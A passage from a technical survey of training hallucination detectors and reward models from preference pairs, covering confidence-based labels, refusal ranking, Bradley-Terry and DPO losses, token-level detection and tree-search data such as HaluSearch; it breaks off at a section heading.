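| Llama-2-7B | Biographies: correct / false claims | Biographies: share correct | Medical: correct / false claims | Medical: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.19 / 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 / 6.75 | 63.5% |
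| Pairs scored with Wikipedia | 17.06 / 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 / 3.47 | 78.3% |
| Pairs scored by confidence | 11.31 / 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 / 4.80 | 70.4% |

Training on preference pairs based on confidence removed almost as many false claims from biographies as training on pairs based on Wikipedia, but only the Wikipedia pairs also increased the number of correct claims. The confidence pairs were less dependable on medicine. With the older Llama-1, they raised the share of correct medical claims only from 63.0% to 64.2%, and the number of false claims went up.

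The comparison is biased towards the Wikipedia route, because FactScore supplied both its training labels and its test scores. Tian and colleagues therefore had people check answers from the Llama-1 model trained on Wikipedia-scored pairs. They found that accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions, so the improvement was not just an artefact of FactScore. They didn't report the same human check for the confidence route.

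Checking claims without documents takes a lot of computation. Llama-1's biographies contained about 26 claims each before preference training, so at 20 samples per claim, scoring one biography takes about 520 short answers. OSCAR's self-check applies the same idea with much less computation, because it uses only the probability of a single "No".

Grouping the answers also introduces errors. Tian and colleagues compared simple word matching with GPT-3.5 for deciding whether two answers meant the same thing. With word matching, 84.0% of claims in biographies were correct, compared with 79.4% with GPT-3.5. They suspect that word matching errs in a consistent direction, while GPT-3.5 can err in either direction. Preference pairs depend only on which score is higher, so a consistent bias does less damage than random noise.

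### Where a refusal belongs

A test based on claims has nothing to count when the model replies "I don't know", and checkers label that reply differently. In *Beyond Component Strength* (2025), one checker labelled a system's refusals as abstentions, while a stricter one labelled them as unsupported. The stricter labels produced a hallucination rate of 40% on ten questions, even though the system hadn't made anything up.

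Xu and colleagues give refusals a fixed place:

right answer > refusal > wrong answer

A right answer helps the user, a refusal gives no help but does not mislead, and a wrong answer misleads. A model could do best by never answering if refusals ranked above right answers, and would do best by always guessing if they ranked below wrong ones.

How readily a model should refuse depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −c, and that the model has a chance p of being right. Answering is worth p − c(1 − p) on average, so the model should answer when

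p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is three times the reward, as it might be in medicine, the threshold rises to 75%.

Preference pairs record an order and not a cost, so Xu and colleagues set the balance through their choice of pairs. They sampled several answers from Llama-2-Chat 7B to each question and applied three rules:

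- If every answer was right, they preferred a right answer to a refusal.
- If some were right, they preferred a right answer to a wrong one.
- If none were right, they preferred a refusal to a wrong answer.

If the model hadn't produced a refusal, the researchers took one from a list of 50. Under these rules, a question that the model gets right once in ten tries produces no pair containing a refusal, although refusing might well be better than guessing at those odds.

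These rules require a known answer. For questions without one, the researchers used agreement among the samples. If more than half gave the same answer, they ranked answering above refusing, and if fewer than half did, they ranked refusing higher. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, ignoring the supplied solutions when they built the training pairs.

A reward model trained only on general data about helpful responses chose the better response in 58.6% of new arithmetic comparisons. Adding arithmetic pairs based on known answers to its training data raised this to 84.4%. On GSM8K comparisons, the model scored 51.6% with the general data alone, 53.4% after adding pairs based only on agreement, and 67.1% after adding both kinds of pairs. Xu and colleagues attribute the small gain from agreement alone to noisy labels. Agreement seems to work better alongside known answers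 than in place of them.

They then used reinforcement learning to train Llama-2-Chat with this reward model. On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 38.8% of responses to 18.1%, but correct answers fell from 58.9% to 50.1%, because the model had learned to refuse some questions that it could have answered. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) similarly finds that other methods based on consistency or on probing a model's knowledge reduce wrong answers mainly by abstaining, and so lose many correct answers.

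### Asking a judge model

A judge without a reference answer or documents needs only a prompt, so it can label almost any text. Cheng and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 as a judge for their search trees. Such a judge can also relabel preference data that people or models have already ranked for general quality.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) started from about 80,000 preference pairs. Annotators judging general quality can favor a confident answer over a true one. If the question is the capital of Australia, for example, an annotator might prefer a fluent sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra". The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label each response as factual or hallucinated, and they swapped the two responses if the preferred one was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual.

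With ordinary DPO, the swaps reduced the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 8.0% to 3.6%, but that of Qwen3-8B only from 30.2% to 28.0%. GPT-4o-mini also graded these results, so its errors could affect both the training labels and the test. On a sample of outputs, its assessments had a correlation of 0.8 with human ones, which is fairly strong but leaves room for such errors. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that a yes-or-no label cannot express a partly correct answer or a missing caveat.

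If the same judge labels the training and test sets, a detector can score well by copying that judge's peculiarities. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* partly addresses this by using a Qwen model to label its training set and a Llama model to label its test set, though both models may still label some of the same false claims as true.

### Training a sentence annotator

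Gu and colleagues took their labels for Mask-DPO from ANAH-v2, a model trained to mark hallucinated sentences. If answer A were the better of a pair, the masks would exclude its sentence about 1927 from training and keep the other three.

Gu and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and paired the one with the highest share of true sentences with the one with the lowest. They dropped a pair if its preferred answer contained no true sentence or its rejected answer contained no false one, because the masks would have left nothing in that answer to learn from.

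Gu and colleagues also compared ANAH-v2 with FactScore as a source of labels. When ANAH-v2 graded the results, training on its labels without masks scored 68.44%, against 56.83% for FactTune, which uses FactScore's labels. When FactScore graded them, the scores were nearly equal, at 23.43% and 22.67%. They conclude that the choice of labeller clearly matters, since ANAH-v2's labels scored higher under both graders, but the lead under FactScore was less than one point, which is weak support.

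An annotator's training also limits where it can be trusted. ANAH-v2 had not been trained to judge biographies, so Gu and colleagues graded those with FactScore alone. By that measure, Mask-DPO raised the share of correct claims from 30.29% to 39.39%. The trained model made about half as many false claims per biography, but also fewer correct ones, down from 16.83 to 12.16.

The number of topics in the preference data also matters. Training on one question about each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.03%, while training on three questions about each of 894 topics gave 65.04%. Both sets contained 2,682 questions, so the same amount of labelling seems to give better results when it covers more topics.

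### Combining imperfect tests

Since the tests fail in different ways, one can sometimes correct another. Su and colleagues compared 13 detectors based on a model's confidence or internal signals with four that checked retrieved evidence, using two writer models and six sets of questions. They scored each detector by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. The best confidence-based detector won 7 of the 12 comparisons, a small lead given that the confidence group had more than three times as many detectors.

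The two kinds of detector made different mistakes. When a detector was wrong, one of the other kind was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another of the same kind. Evidence checkers failed when retrieval failed, while confidence methods raised false alarms when the model only varied its phrasing. Combining the two kinds beat each individual detector in 10 of the 12 comparisons. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the best combination had an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.812 for the best individual detector.

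Another approach is to let several judges vote. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) shows that a majority vote lowers the chance of choosing a hallucination if each judge is better than random and the votes are independent. Suppose that each judge wrongly accepts a hallucination 20% of the time. A majority of three accepts it with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

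so the error rate falls by almost half. But if all three judges learned the same false birth year, they will make the same mistake together and the vote won't help.

Judges also differ in quality. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weak models can make an unweighted average less reliable and proposes learning a separate weight for each model.

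*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) avoids weights by filtering the pairs instead. A model writes two similar summaries of a document, and the pair is kept only if two metrics both score the same summary higher. One metric compares the meaning of the summary's sentences with the document's, and the other estimates whether the document implies the summary. Both take little compute. The filter removes between 27% and 37% of the pairs.

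They tested the method on BART, a small summarisation model, with a dataset of news articles. Before preference training, BART scored 61.9 on AlignScore, a separate measure of factual consistency. Training with one metric raised the score to 71.4 or 79.7, depending on the metric. Training with both raised it to 78.5 without the agreement filter and 86.6 with it. Across the 16 combinations of model, dataset and sampling method they tried, the filter raised the score in 11 and lowered it in five, perhaps because it also throws away useful data.

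Pairs of similar summaries also worked better than pairs of very different ones. When Ye and colleagues replaced BART's second summary with a random sample that shared much less wording with the first, the score after training was 72.0 instead of 86.6. This is some evidence for comparing sibling steps, which at least share everything that came before them.

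## How is a reward model trained on these comparisons?

A preference pair records only which of two texts is better, but a reward model has to give a number to a single text. The model learns to do this from pairs by using a training objective, or loss, which is a formula whose value is high when the model's scores disagree with the labels and low when they agree. Training adjusts the model in small steps to reduce the loss.

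Because the reward model is usually a language model with a small scoring layer added, it begins with whatever that language model already knew.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The standard loss for pairs goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Let r(x, y) be the score of text y for prompt x, and let y⁺ and y⁻ be the better and worse texts. The scores imply a probability that y⁺ is better:

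P = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the loss is

L = −ln P

The reward model receives a prompt with two texts and gives each text a score. In an invented example, the texts are the two sentences about Buddy Rich's birthplace, and the one with New York is labelled as better.

| | Score of New York | Score of Chicago | Difference | P | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
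| After training | 1.4 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

Each pair pushes the two scores apart with strength 1 − P, which is 0.57 in the first row and 0.12 in the second. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. This is efficient if the labels are right, but a mislabelled pair pushes hardest once the model has learned to score the true sentence higher. If the program had stored the Chicago sentence as the better one, the scores in the second row would produce a push of 0.88 in the wrong direction.

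Softened labels limit that damage. With the weight α that Xie and colleagues derived from visit counts, and m for the difference in scores, the loss becomes

L = −(1 − α) ln σ(m) − α ln σ(−m)

For α = 0.25 this is lowest at m = ln 3, or about 1.1, so training stops widening the gap there.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it. A score of 1.4 therefore means that the sentence should be preferred to a sibling with a score of 0, not that it is probably true.

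### Tree-PLV: ranking two solutions from the point where they split

In 2024, the Tree-PLV system by He and colleagues applied this loss to search data. They took 6,000 problems each from GSM8K and CommonsenseQA (CSQA) and built a tree for each problem, always continuing from the step with the highest value. With eight rollouts per step and a margin of 0.375, this gave about 100,000 pairs for GSM8K and 120,000 for CSQA. Another 750 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, gave 15,000 pairs. The scorer was Mistral-7B with an added output layer.

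Tree-PLV doesn't train on the two sibling steps alone. The program extends the better step with a rollout that reached the right answer and the worse step with one that reached a wrong answer. The result is two complete solutions with a shared opening, and the loss compares them at every step after they split:

L = −Σᵢ ln σ( r(x, y⁺₁…ᵢ) − r(x, y⁻₁…ᵢ) ), for i from d to n

Here d is the first step at which the solutions differ, n is the last step, and r(x, y₁…ᵢ) is the score after the first i steps.

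In one of their training pairs, a bakery makes 12 pies an hour at a cost of $0.50 each, cuts each pie into three pieces and sells the pieces for $4 each. Both solutions first calculate that 12 pies make 36 pieces. In step 3, the better solution calculates the revenue as $144, while the worse one only repeats that the bakery can make 36 pieces. The worse solution makes its first error in step 4, where it calculates a cost of $1.50 per pie. The loss has terms for steps 3, 4 and 5, so its first term penalizes a true sentence. This is the wrong label for a hallucination detector, though it may help when the aim is to pick the solution most likely to end correctly, because a step that makes no progress can be a bad sign.

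The later terms also have weaker support, because rollouts compare the two solutions directly only at step d. Each step after that takes its label from the final answer, as in any pair of whole answers.

He et al. tested the scorer with best-of-N, using 64 candidates for each mathematics problem and 10 for each commonsense question. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct when Mistral-7B generated the candidates.

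| How the answer was chosen | Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | CSQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | None | 67.55 | 17.00 | 68.14 | 82.86 |
| Outcome reward model | Right or wrong, per answer | 70.74 | 14.40 | 63.96 | 67.14 |
| Math-Shepherd | Right or wrong, per step | 74.91 | 21.20 | 70.11 | 79.22 |
| Tree-PLV | Preference pairs | 82.79 | 26.80 | 72.97 | 83.25 |

Tree-PLV beat both verifiers trained on binary labels, with 22.7% as much training data as Math-Shepherd. The two systems differ in both data and loss, so the table doesn't show how much the loss contributed. He and colleagues came closer to isolating its effect in a separate comparison, where they trained on whole answers with either preferences or binary labels. Preferences did better, and step-level preferences did better still. Tree-PLV's advantage shrank with a stronger writer model. With WizardMath-7B,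 it chose correctly on 90.14% of GSM8K problems, compared with 89.16% for Math-Shepherd and 88.93% for a majority vote.

These experiments measure reasoning accuracy, not factual hallucination. A candidate counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if earlier steps contain false statements. He and colleagues used only the score at the end of each solution and didn't test whether the scorer gives its lowest step score to the false step. On StrategyQA, which depends heavily on factual knowledge, the lead over a simple majority vote ranged from 0.4 to 4.9 points across three writer models.

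### Labelling each step on its own

The binary verifiers in that table use a pointwise loss, which looks at one text at a time. The input is a step with everything before it, and the output is a probability p that the step is good. If the label y is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

If the model gives the Chicago sentence a probability of 0.7, the loss is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20. Lowering the probability to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.11. *SPARE* (2025), a method for labelling reasoning steps automatically, trains its reward model this way and uses the probability at the last step as the score for the whole solution.

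The label can also be a grade between 0 and 1. With the step values from the earlier example, the targets would be 0.875 for New York, 0.625 for the sentence about Rich's family and 0.25 for Chicago. The loss is lowest when p equals the target, and so is squared error, (y − p)². Graded labels keep more information from the rollouts, but the reward model's output then estimates how often the writer model succeeds from that point. A perfectly trained reward model would therefore give the family sentence only 0.625, even though the sentence is true.

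Another problem with pointwise training is that good steps greatly outnumber bad ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examines PRM800K, a large public dataset of mathematical steps labelled by people. It reports that 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. A model trained on such data can keep its loss fairly low by rating most steps as correct. On PRMBench, a test with known step errors, Qwen-PRM-7B correctly classified 95.4% of the correct steps but only 30.7% of the wrong ones.

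For best-of-N, approving wrong answers does more lasting harm than rejecting right ones. Suppose that a scorer simply accepts or rejects each answer, that a share p of the answers are right, and that the scorer accepts every right answer and a share a of the wrong ones. As N grows, the chance that the chosen answer is right approaches

p / ( p + (1 − p) a )

If half the answers are right and the scorer accepts 40% of the wrong ones, at most 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 71% of the accepted answers are right, and sampling more answers can't raise that limit. A scorer that never accepts a wrong answer has no such limit. If it rejects many right ones, the system only has to sample more before one passes.

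Agrawal and colleagues therefore replaced the pointwise loss with the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to pairs of single steps that follow the same text. The human labels gave them about 26,000 pairs, and they raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps of the same solution as the worse option. The share of wrong steps that the scorer approved on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the drop can't be attributed to the loss alone because the method also introduces harder pairs gradually. In a small simulation that changed only the loss, the pairwise version ranked close pairs more accurately.

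The extra pairs would need care when used to train a hallucination detector, because a correct later step can count as worse if it comes too early, such as giving the solution of an equation before simplifying it. A model trained on such pairs learns to judge whether a sentence belongs at that point as well as whether it is true.

### PRM+: two scores and a gate

PRM+ combines both kinds of loss and applies them to open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer to match. In *Boosting Policy and Process Reward Models with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote answers one paragraph at a time. A general-purpose reward model, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, scored the finished answers, and the search passed those scores back up the tree.

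At each branching point, the program keeps the paragraphs with the highest and lowest values. It uses each one as a separate training example rather than as half of a preference pair, and a model based on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct learns to predict the paragraph's value by minimizing squared error.

A second output learns a simpler target, the answer's final score divided by its number of paragraphs. If an answer scores 12 and has four paragraphs, the target for each paragraph is 3. Chan and colleagues added this target because step values alone were noisy. It is less noisy, but it doesn't show which paragraph contains an error, since a paragraph with an invented date gets the same credit as the others in its answer.

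The third component is a gating network, which reads the text and decides how much weight each output gets at each paragraph. If v and c are the two predicted scores at paragraph t, and g₁ and g₂ are their weights, the answer's score is

R = Σₜ [ g₁(t) v(t) + g₂(t) c(t) ]

The Bradley-Terry loss is used only to train the gate. This training uses pairs of whole answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of general preference data, rather than pairs from the search trees.

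In best-of-N tests with up to 16 candidates, the answers PRM+ selected kept improving as N grew, while those selected by three outcome reward models improved little. Using both outputs worked better than using either alone. PRM+ also guided answer generation better than a public process reward model from Skywork. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the Skywork model's narrower domain, so a step scorer trained on mathematics may not work on biographies.

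But the results are win rates, meaning how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the chosen answer to a reference response, and the training labels also reflect general quality. A fluent answer with an invented detail could score well in both training and evaluation. PRM+ therefore shows that tree values can train a useful scorer for open-ended text, but not that the scorer detects hallucinations.

### Labelling every token

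A sentence can be mostly right. In "Buddy Rich, a jazz drummer, was born in Chicago in 1917", only "Chicago" is false. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* presents TokenHD, a detector that takes a question with a complete answer and estimates the probability that each token (a word or part of a word) is hallucinated. The answer doesn't have to be split into steps.

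Four critic models, R1-Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, label the training data. Each quotes the passages it flags as wrong, but only 64% of the quotations matched the answer word for word. Having o4-mini correct the quotations raised the share to 98%. The program then combines the critics' verdicts into a label between 0 and 1 for each token. It weights each critic by how well it agrees with stronger models on a small validation set, giving o4-mini a weight of about 0.6 and GPT-4.1 about 0.3.

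Hallucinated tokens are rare, so plain cross-entropy would teach the detector to give low scores almost everywhere. TokenHD weights the two parts of the loss differently. For a token with label a and predicted score s,

L = −[ w₁ a ln s + w₀ (1 − a) ln(1 − s) ]

where w₁ is the share of tokens that are clean and w₀ is the share that are hallucinated. If five of an answer's 100 tokens are hallucinated, w₁ is 0.95 and w₀ is 0.05. Each hallucinated token then counts 19 times as much as a clean one, and the two groups have equal total weight. This weighting improved detection on all four mathematics benchmarks.

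The test on Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, scores wrong and correct answers separately. For wrong answers, the score is F1 over hallucinated tokens, as a percentage. For correct answers, it is the percentage of tokens that the detector does not flag.

| Model | Wrong answers (F1) | Correct answers (unflagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, before training | 9.86 | 98.94 |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.64 | 94.83 |
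| TokenHD-8B | 64.55 | 98.71 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.05 | 99.78 |
| o4-mini | 71.39 | 99.93 |

The smallest detector outscored QwQ-32B on wrong answers, even though QwQ-32B is about 50 times larger and helped label the detector's training data. On correct answers, though, the detector falsely flagged 5.17% of tokens, compared with 0.22% for QwQ-32B. In a correct solution of 400 tokens, that is about 21 tokens instead of one. The 8B version flagged 1.29%, so a larger detector raises fewer false alarms but doesn't eliminate them.

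The loss may contribute to these false alarms. The formula calculates the weights separately for each answer, so in an answer with no hallucinated tokens, w₀ is zero and the term that rewards low scores on clean tokens disappears. If the formula is applied as written, fully correct answers do almost nothing to train the detector not to flag correct text.

TokenHD-8B also scored 64.55 on wrong answers, while a 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 34.58. The comparison favours TokenHD because the process reward model scores whole steps, and each token received its step's score. Even a perfect step scorer would lose precision on the correct words around an error.

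Ranking whole answers requires a rule for combining token scores into one score per answer. On Math-500 questions that GPT-4o-mini had first answered wrongly, the researchers sampled ten new answers and used TokenHD-8B to choose one. Choosing the answer with the lowest average hallucination score across all tokens gave the right answer 31.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for a majority vote. Using only the lowest token score in each answer raised this to 35.2%. This is strange, since the token with the lowest score is presumably not where the error is, and it suggests that token scores also carry some information about the whole answer.

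The training answers were all mathematical, and most of the errors were faulty calculations or inferences. The 8B detector scored 49.37 on wrong answers to programming problems from CodeElo. Adding code to the training data raised that score to 73.61.

### Writing a verdict, with or without a critique

A reward model can also keep its ability to write. In the simplest version, a prompt asks whether the text is correct, and the score is the probability that the model's next word is "Yes":

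r(x, y) = P( "Yes" | x, y, question )

OSCAR's self-check uses this kind of score without special training. A model can also be trained to produce the score, using cross-entropy on the words "Yes" and "No". The loss is the same as for binary labels, and only the form of the output differs.

The longer version writes a critique before its verdict, as Cheng and colleagues trained their hallucination reward model to do. Writing the critique lets the model work things out, such as recalculating a sum, before giving its verdict. However, there is usually no single correct critique to compare the model's critique with.

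Training therefore tends to have two stages. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both to train Mix-GRM, which is built on Qwen3-8B. The model is first trained to imitate about 9,000 example critiques. It is then trained by reinforcement learning on 21,000 further comparisons, where the reward depends only on whether its verdict matches the label.

The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples several critiques for the same comparison and measures each against the group:

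advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose six of eight critiques reach the right verdict, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right critique gets an advantage of about +0.58 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets about −1.73 and becomes less likely. If all eight are right, the rewards are equal and the comparison provides no training signal.

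This method never checks the critique. A model that guesses between two candidates will be right half the time, and when it is right, training will reinforce whatever critique it wrote. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that the verdicts and critiques of current models are often inconsistent. A reader who relies on such a critique could get a correct warning with the wrong explanation.

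The content of the critique also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared reward models that list many criteria in their critiques with models that first solve the problem and then judge the answers. After the imitation stage, models that solved the problem first scored 72.8% on questions with objectively correct answers, compared with 70.2% for those that listed criteria. On matters of taste, they scored lower, at 65.9% compared with 69.3%. In one chemistry example, the model that listed criteria chose a longer answer containing a false claim about reactivity, while the model that worked through the reaction chose the correct answer. Hallucination detection is closer to judging questions with objectively correct answers, so a critique that checks the claim should suit it better than one that surveys clarity, tone and detail.

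After training on a mixture of both kinds, Mix-GRM averaged 79.4 across five reward-model benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-8B, which outputs a single number and was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged 76.5 but scored higher on two of the five. Mix-GRM's advantage requires generating about 730 tokens per comparison.

### HARPO: learning from human labels

All of the generative training above needs labels. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from people instead of a search. Its reward model was trained on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which annotators marked each passage that the source doesn't support. The model reads a source and an answer, decides whether the answer contains a hallucination, and quotes the unsupported passages.

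They trained it from Qwen3-4B with GRPO and this reward:

- 0 if the output isn't in the required format
- 1 if the format is valid but the verdict is wrong
- 1 + span F1 if the verdict is right, where span F1 measures the overlap between the quoted passages and the human ones

Two outputs with the right verdict can therefore receive rewards anywhere from 1 to 2, depending on how well they identify the hallucinated words. This partly fixes the weakness of rewarding verdicts alone, because an output that guesses the right verdict but flags the wrong sentence receives a much lower reward.

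On the RAGTruth test set, the model reached an F1 of 78.08% for whole answers, compared with 74.58% for Qwen3-4B before training and 66.37% for a version trained only to imitate labelled examples. That version had a precision of 81% but a recall of 56%. Removing the span reward and keeping the verdict lowered F1 slightly, to 77.40%, but cut the overlap with the marked passages from 50.38% to 44.43%.

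Results varied widely by task. On question answering, imitation beat reinforcement learning, with an F1 of 70.48% against 67.75%. Reinforcement learning gained most of its overall lead on descriptions of structured data, a task that neither version had trained on, where it scored 83.94% against 65.09%. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 85.41% on that task, so reinforcement learning's main advantage here was that it preserved more of the model's existing ability.

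Yu and colleagues note that passage-level labels cost much more than a yes-or-no label for each answer. HARPO's labels come from people marking natural errors. This avoids the confusion between false and unhelpful steps that rollouts introduce, but collecting more labels this way costs more than generating them with rollouts.

### The reward hidden in DPO

DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss without a scoring layer. The derivation starts from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, π_ref. For any reward r, the best possible model under that penalty is

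π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β ln Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both texts in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. That leaves the DPO loss:

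L = −ln σ( β ln [ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β ln [ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

The input is again a prompt with two texts, and the output is an updated writer model. *GIFT* (2025) points out that the cancellation is also why DPO can't learn from a single graded text.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the probability of the New York sentence from 0.010 to 0.020 and lowers that of the Chicago sentence from 0.008 to 0.002. The two sentences' rewards are then 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07 and 0.1 × ln 0.25 ≈ −0.14. The difference is 0.21, which gives a loss of 0.59, down from 0.69 when the two models are identical.

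*Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes this reward as a sum over tokens, so adding the terms for one sentence gives a score for that step without step labels.

This hidden reward, though, is tied to particular words, which is a serious drawback for a hallucination detector because it has to recognise the same claim in many wordings. Raising the reward for "Rich was born in New York" may leave the reward for "New York was Rich's birthplace" unchanged, or even lower it. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of scorer from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The scorer with an added layer was usually more accurate when they paraphrased or translated the test answers.

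Razin and colleagues found evidence against another explanation, that the hidden reward does worse because the model must learn to write correct answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle in which it is easy to check a route through a network but hard to find one. The hidden reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, although the model couldn't produce a single valid route. It also matched or outperformed the added layer when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

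Comparisons between finished models also favor a scoring layer over DPO, but they are weaker evidence because the models were trained on different data. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle varied preferences, a Llama model with a scoring layer averaged 64.7, while a DPO-trained Llama model of the same size averaged 55.4.

### Choosing an objective

The Bradley-Terry loss suits best-of-N and choosing between next steps, since both only require ranking the candidates. It is also the natural fit for sibling pairs, as long as the labels reflect truth and not just progress towards an answer.

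To flag errors for a reader, a reward model needs scores that mean the same thing across prompts, which favors training on binary labels for each step or token. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so a score of 0.5 could be good for one question and bad for another, and a single threshold may not work for both. Token labels are better if the reader should see which words are wrong, as long as false alarms on correct text are rare enough that people keep reading the flags.

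Critiques are worth generating when checking a claim requires some reasoning, or when an editor wants an explanation. They are poorly suited to a large search, because scoring ten steps in each of 16 candidates with critiques as long as Mix-GRM's would take about 117,000 tokens per question, whereas a scoring layer doesn't need to generate any text.

DPO is the most direct way to train a writer model to hallucinate less when no separate detector is needed. Reinforcement learning needs a detector to score every new answer, so the detector should take little compute to run. It should also rarely approve false text, because the writer model will learn to produce more of whatever the detector approves.

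## How well does a reward model trained on tree-search data work?

HaluSearch is probably the most direct test of a hallucination reward model trained on tree-search data. Cheng and colleagues designed it to make a language model answer factual questions more accurately. The model writes its answer one sentence at a time using MCTS, and a scorer grades the results so that the search can favor more reliable sentences. Cheng and colleagues first used GPT-4 as the scorer, then replaced it with small reward models they trained on answers from the search trees.

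The best of the trained reward models guided the search about as well as GPT-4 on the two kinds of question that supplied the training data. One of the two writer models did noticeably worse on SimpleQA, which supplied no training data, when a trained reward model replaced GPT-4. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how often their reward models recognise a false sentence, so HaluSearch is better evidence about answering questions than about detecting hallucinations.

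### From search trees to training data

Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 training questions from HaluEval-QA and 500 from TruthfulQA. HaluEval-QA contains factual questions, such as whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. TruthfulQA asks about things that people often get wrong, such as whether unicorns were easily caught in medieval times. The team ran the search on all 1,500 questions and collected the finished answers from the rollouts.

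GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 means the most hallucination. It had access to the correct answer while grading. For a second set of training data, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer before grading it.

Cheng and colleagues then removed near-duplicates with TF-IDF, which compares texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. This keeps the reward model from training on the same answer many times, but a strict filter could also drop one of two biographies that differ only in saying New York or Chicago, because they share almost all their words. A hallucination detector most needs to learn this kind of contrast.

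They also balanced the number of examples at each grade so that a reward model couldn't do well by always giving the most common grade. This left 52,000 graded answers and 38,000 answers with critiques. The writer models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and each was also the starting point for its own reward model.

### Single grades and preference pairs

Cheng and colleagues train each reward model to take a single answer and generate either the grade that GPT-4 gave it or the critique followed by the grade. They call the training data "preference data", but the models never compare two answers.

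The grades would be easy to turn into preference pairs. Two answers to the same question form a pair if their grades differ, and the answer with the lower grade is the better one. The 52,000 examples come to about 35 per question. A question with seven answers at each of the five grades would give 490 pairs, or 294 if the grades in a pair had to differ by at least two. Most questions would give fewer, because the grades are balanced across the whole dataset and not within each question, so an easy question might have almost all 1s.

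The trees could also supply pairs of sibling steps, in which the sentence with the lower average rollout grade counts as better. *ProRAG* (2026), which answers questions from retrieved documents, trains a process reward model on step-level pairs from a search tree. A model labels the better step in each pair based on logical validity. These labels therefore assess the step itself, while an average of rollout grades mostly reflects the text after it.

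### What the grade measures

The grading prompt defines the grade as the likelihood of hallucinations in the continuation of an answer, so the grade is partly a forecast. A grade of 1 means that the continuation will be accurate, relevant and well supported, and a grade of 5 means that it will probably contain major errors or fabrications. The grade also covers irrelevant content, which isn't hallucination in the usual sense.

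The training answers were already complete, so GPT-4 had nothing to forecast and presumably graded the text it was given. The reward model also mostly scores finished answers during the search, where a new sentence's value is the average score of its five rollouts. The exception is a shortcut in the published algorithm that scores an unfinished answer directly. Those scores may be less reliable because the reward model's training data contained no unfinished answers.

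A sentence can make later false statements more likely without being false itself. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, "Unicorns were mythical creatures in medieval times" gets a 1, while "No, unicorns were not easily caught in medieval times" gets a 3. The second sentence isn't false, since nobody caught any unicorns, but it implies that they were real animals, which makes a false continuation more likely. It is sensible to steer the writer model away from that sentence, but flagging it to a reader as a probable hallucination would be a false alarm.

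### A scale that points the wrong way

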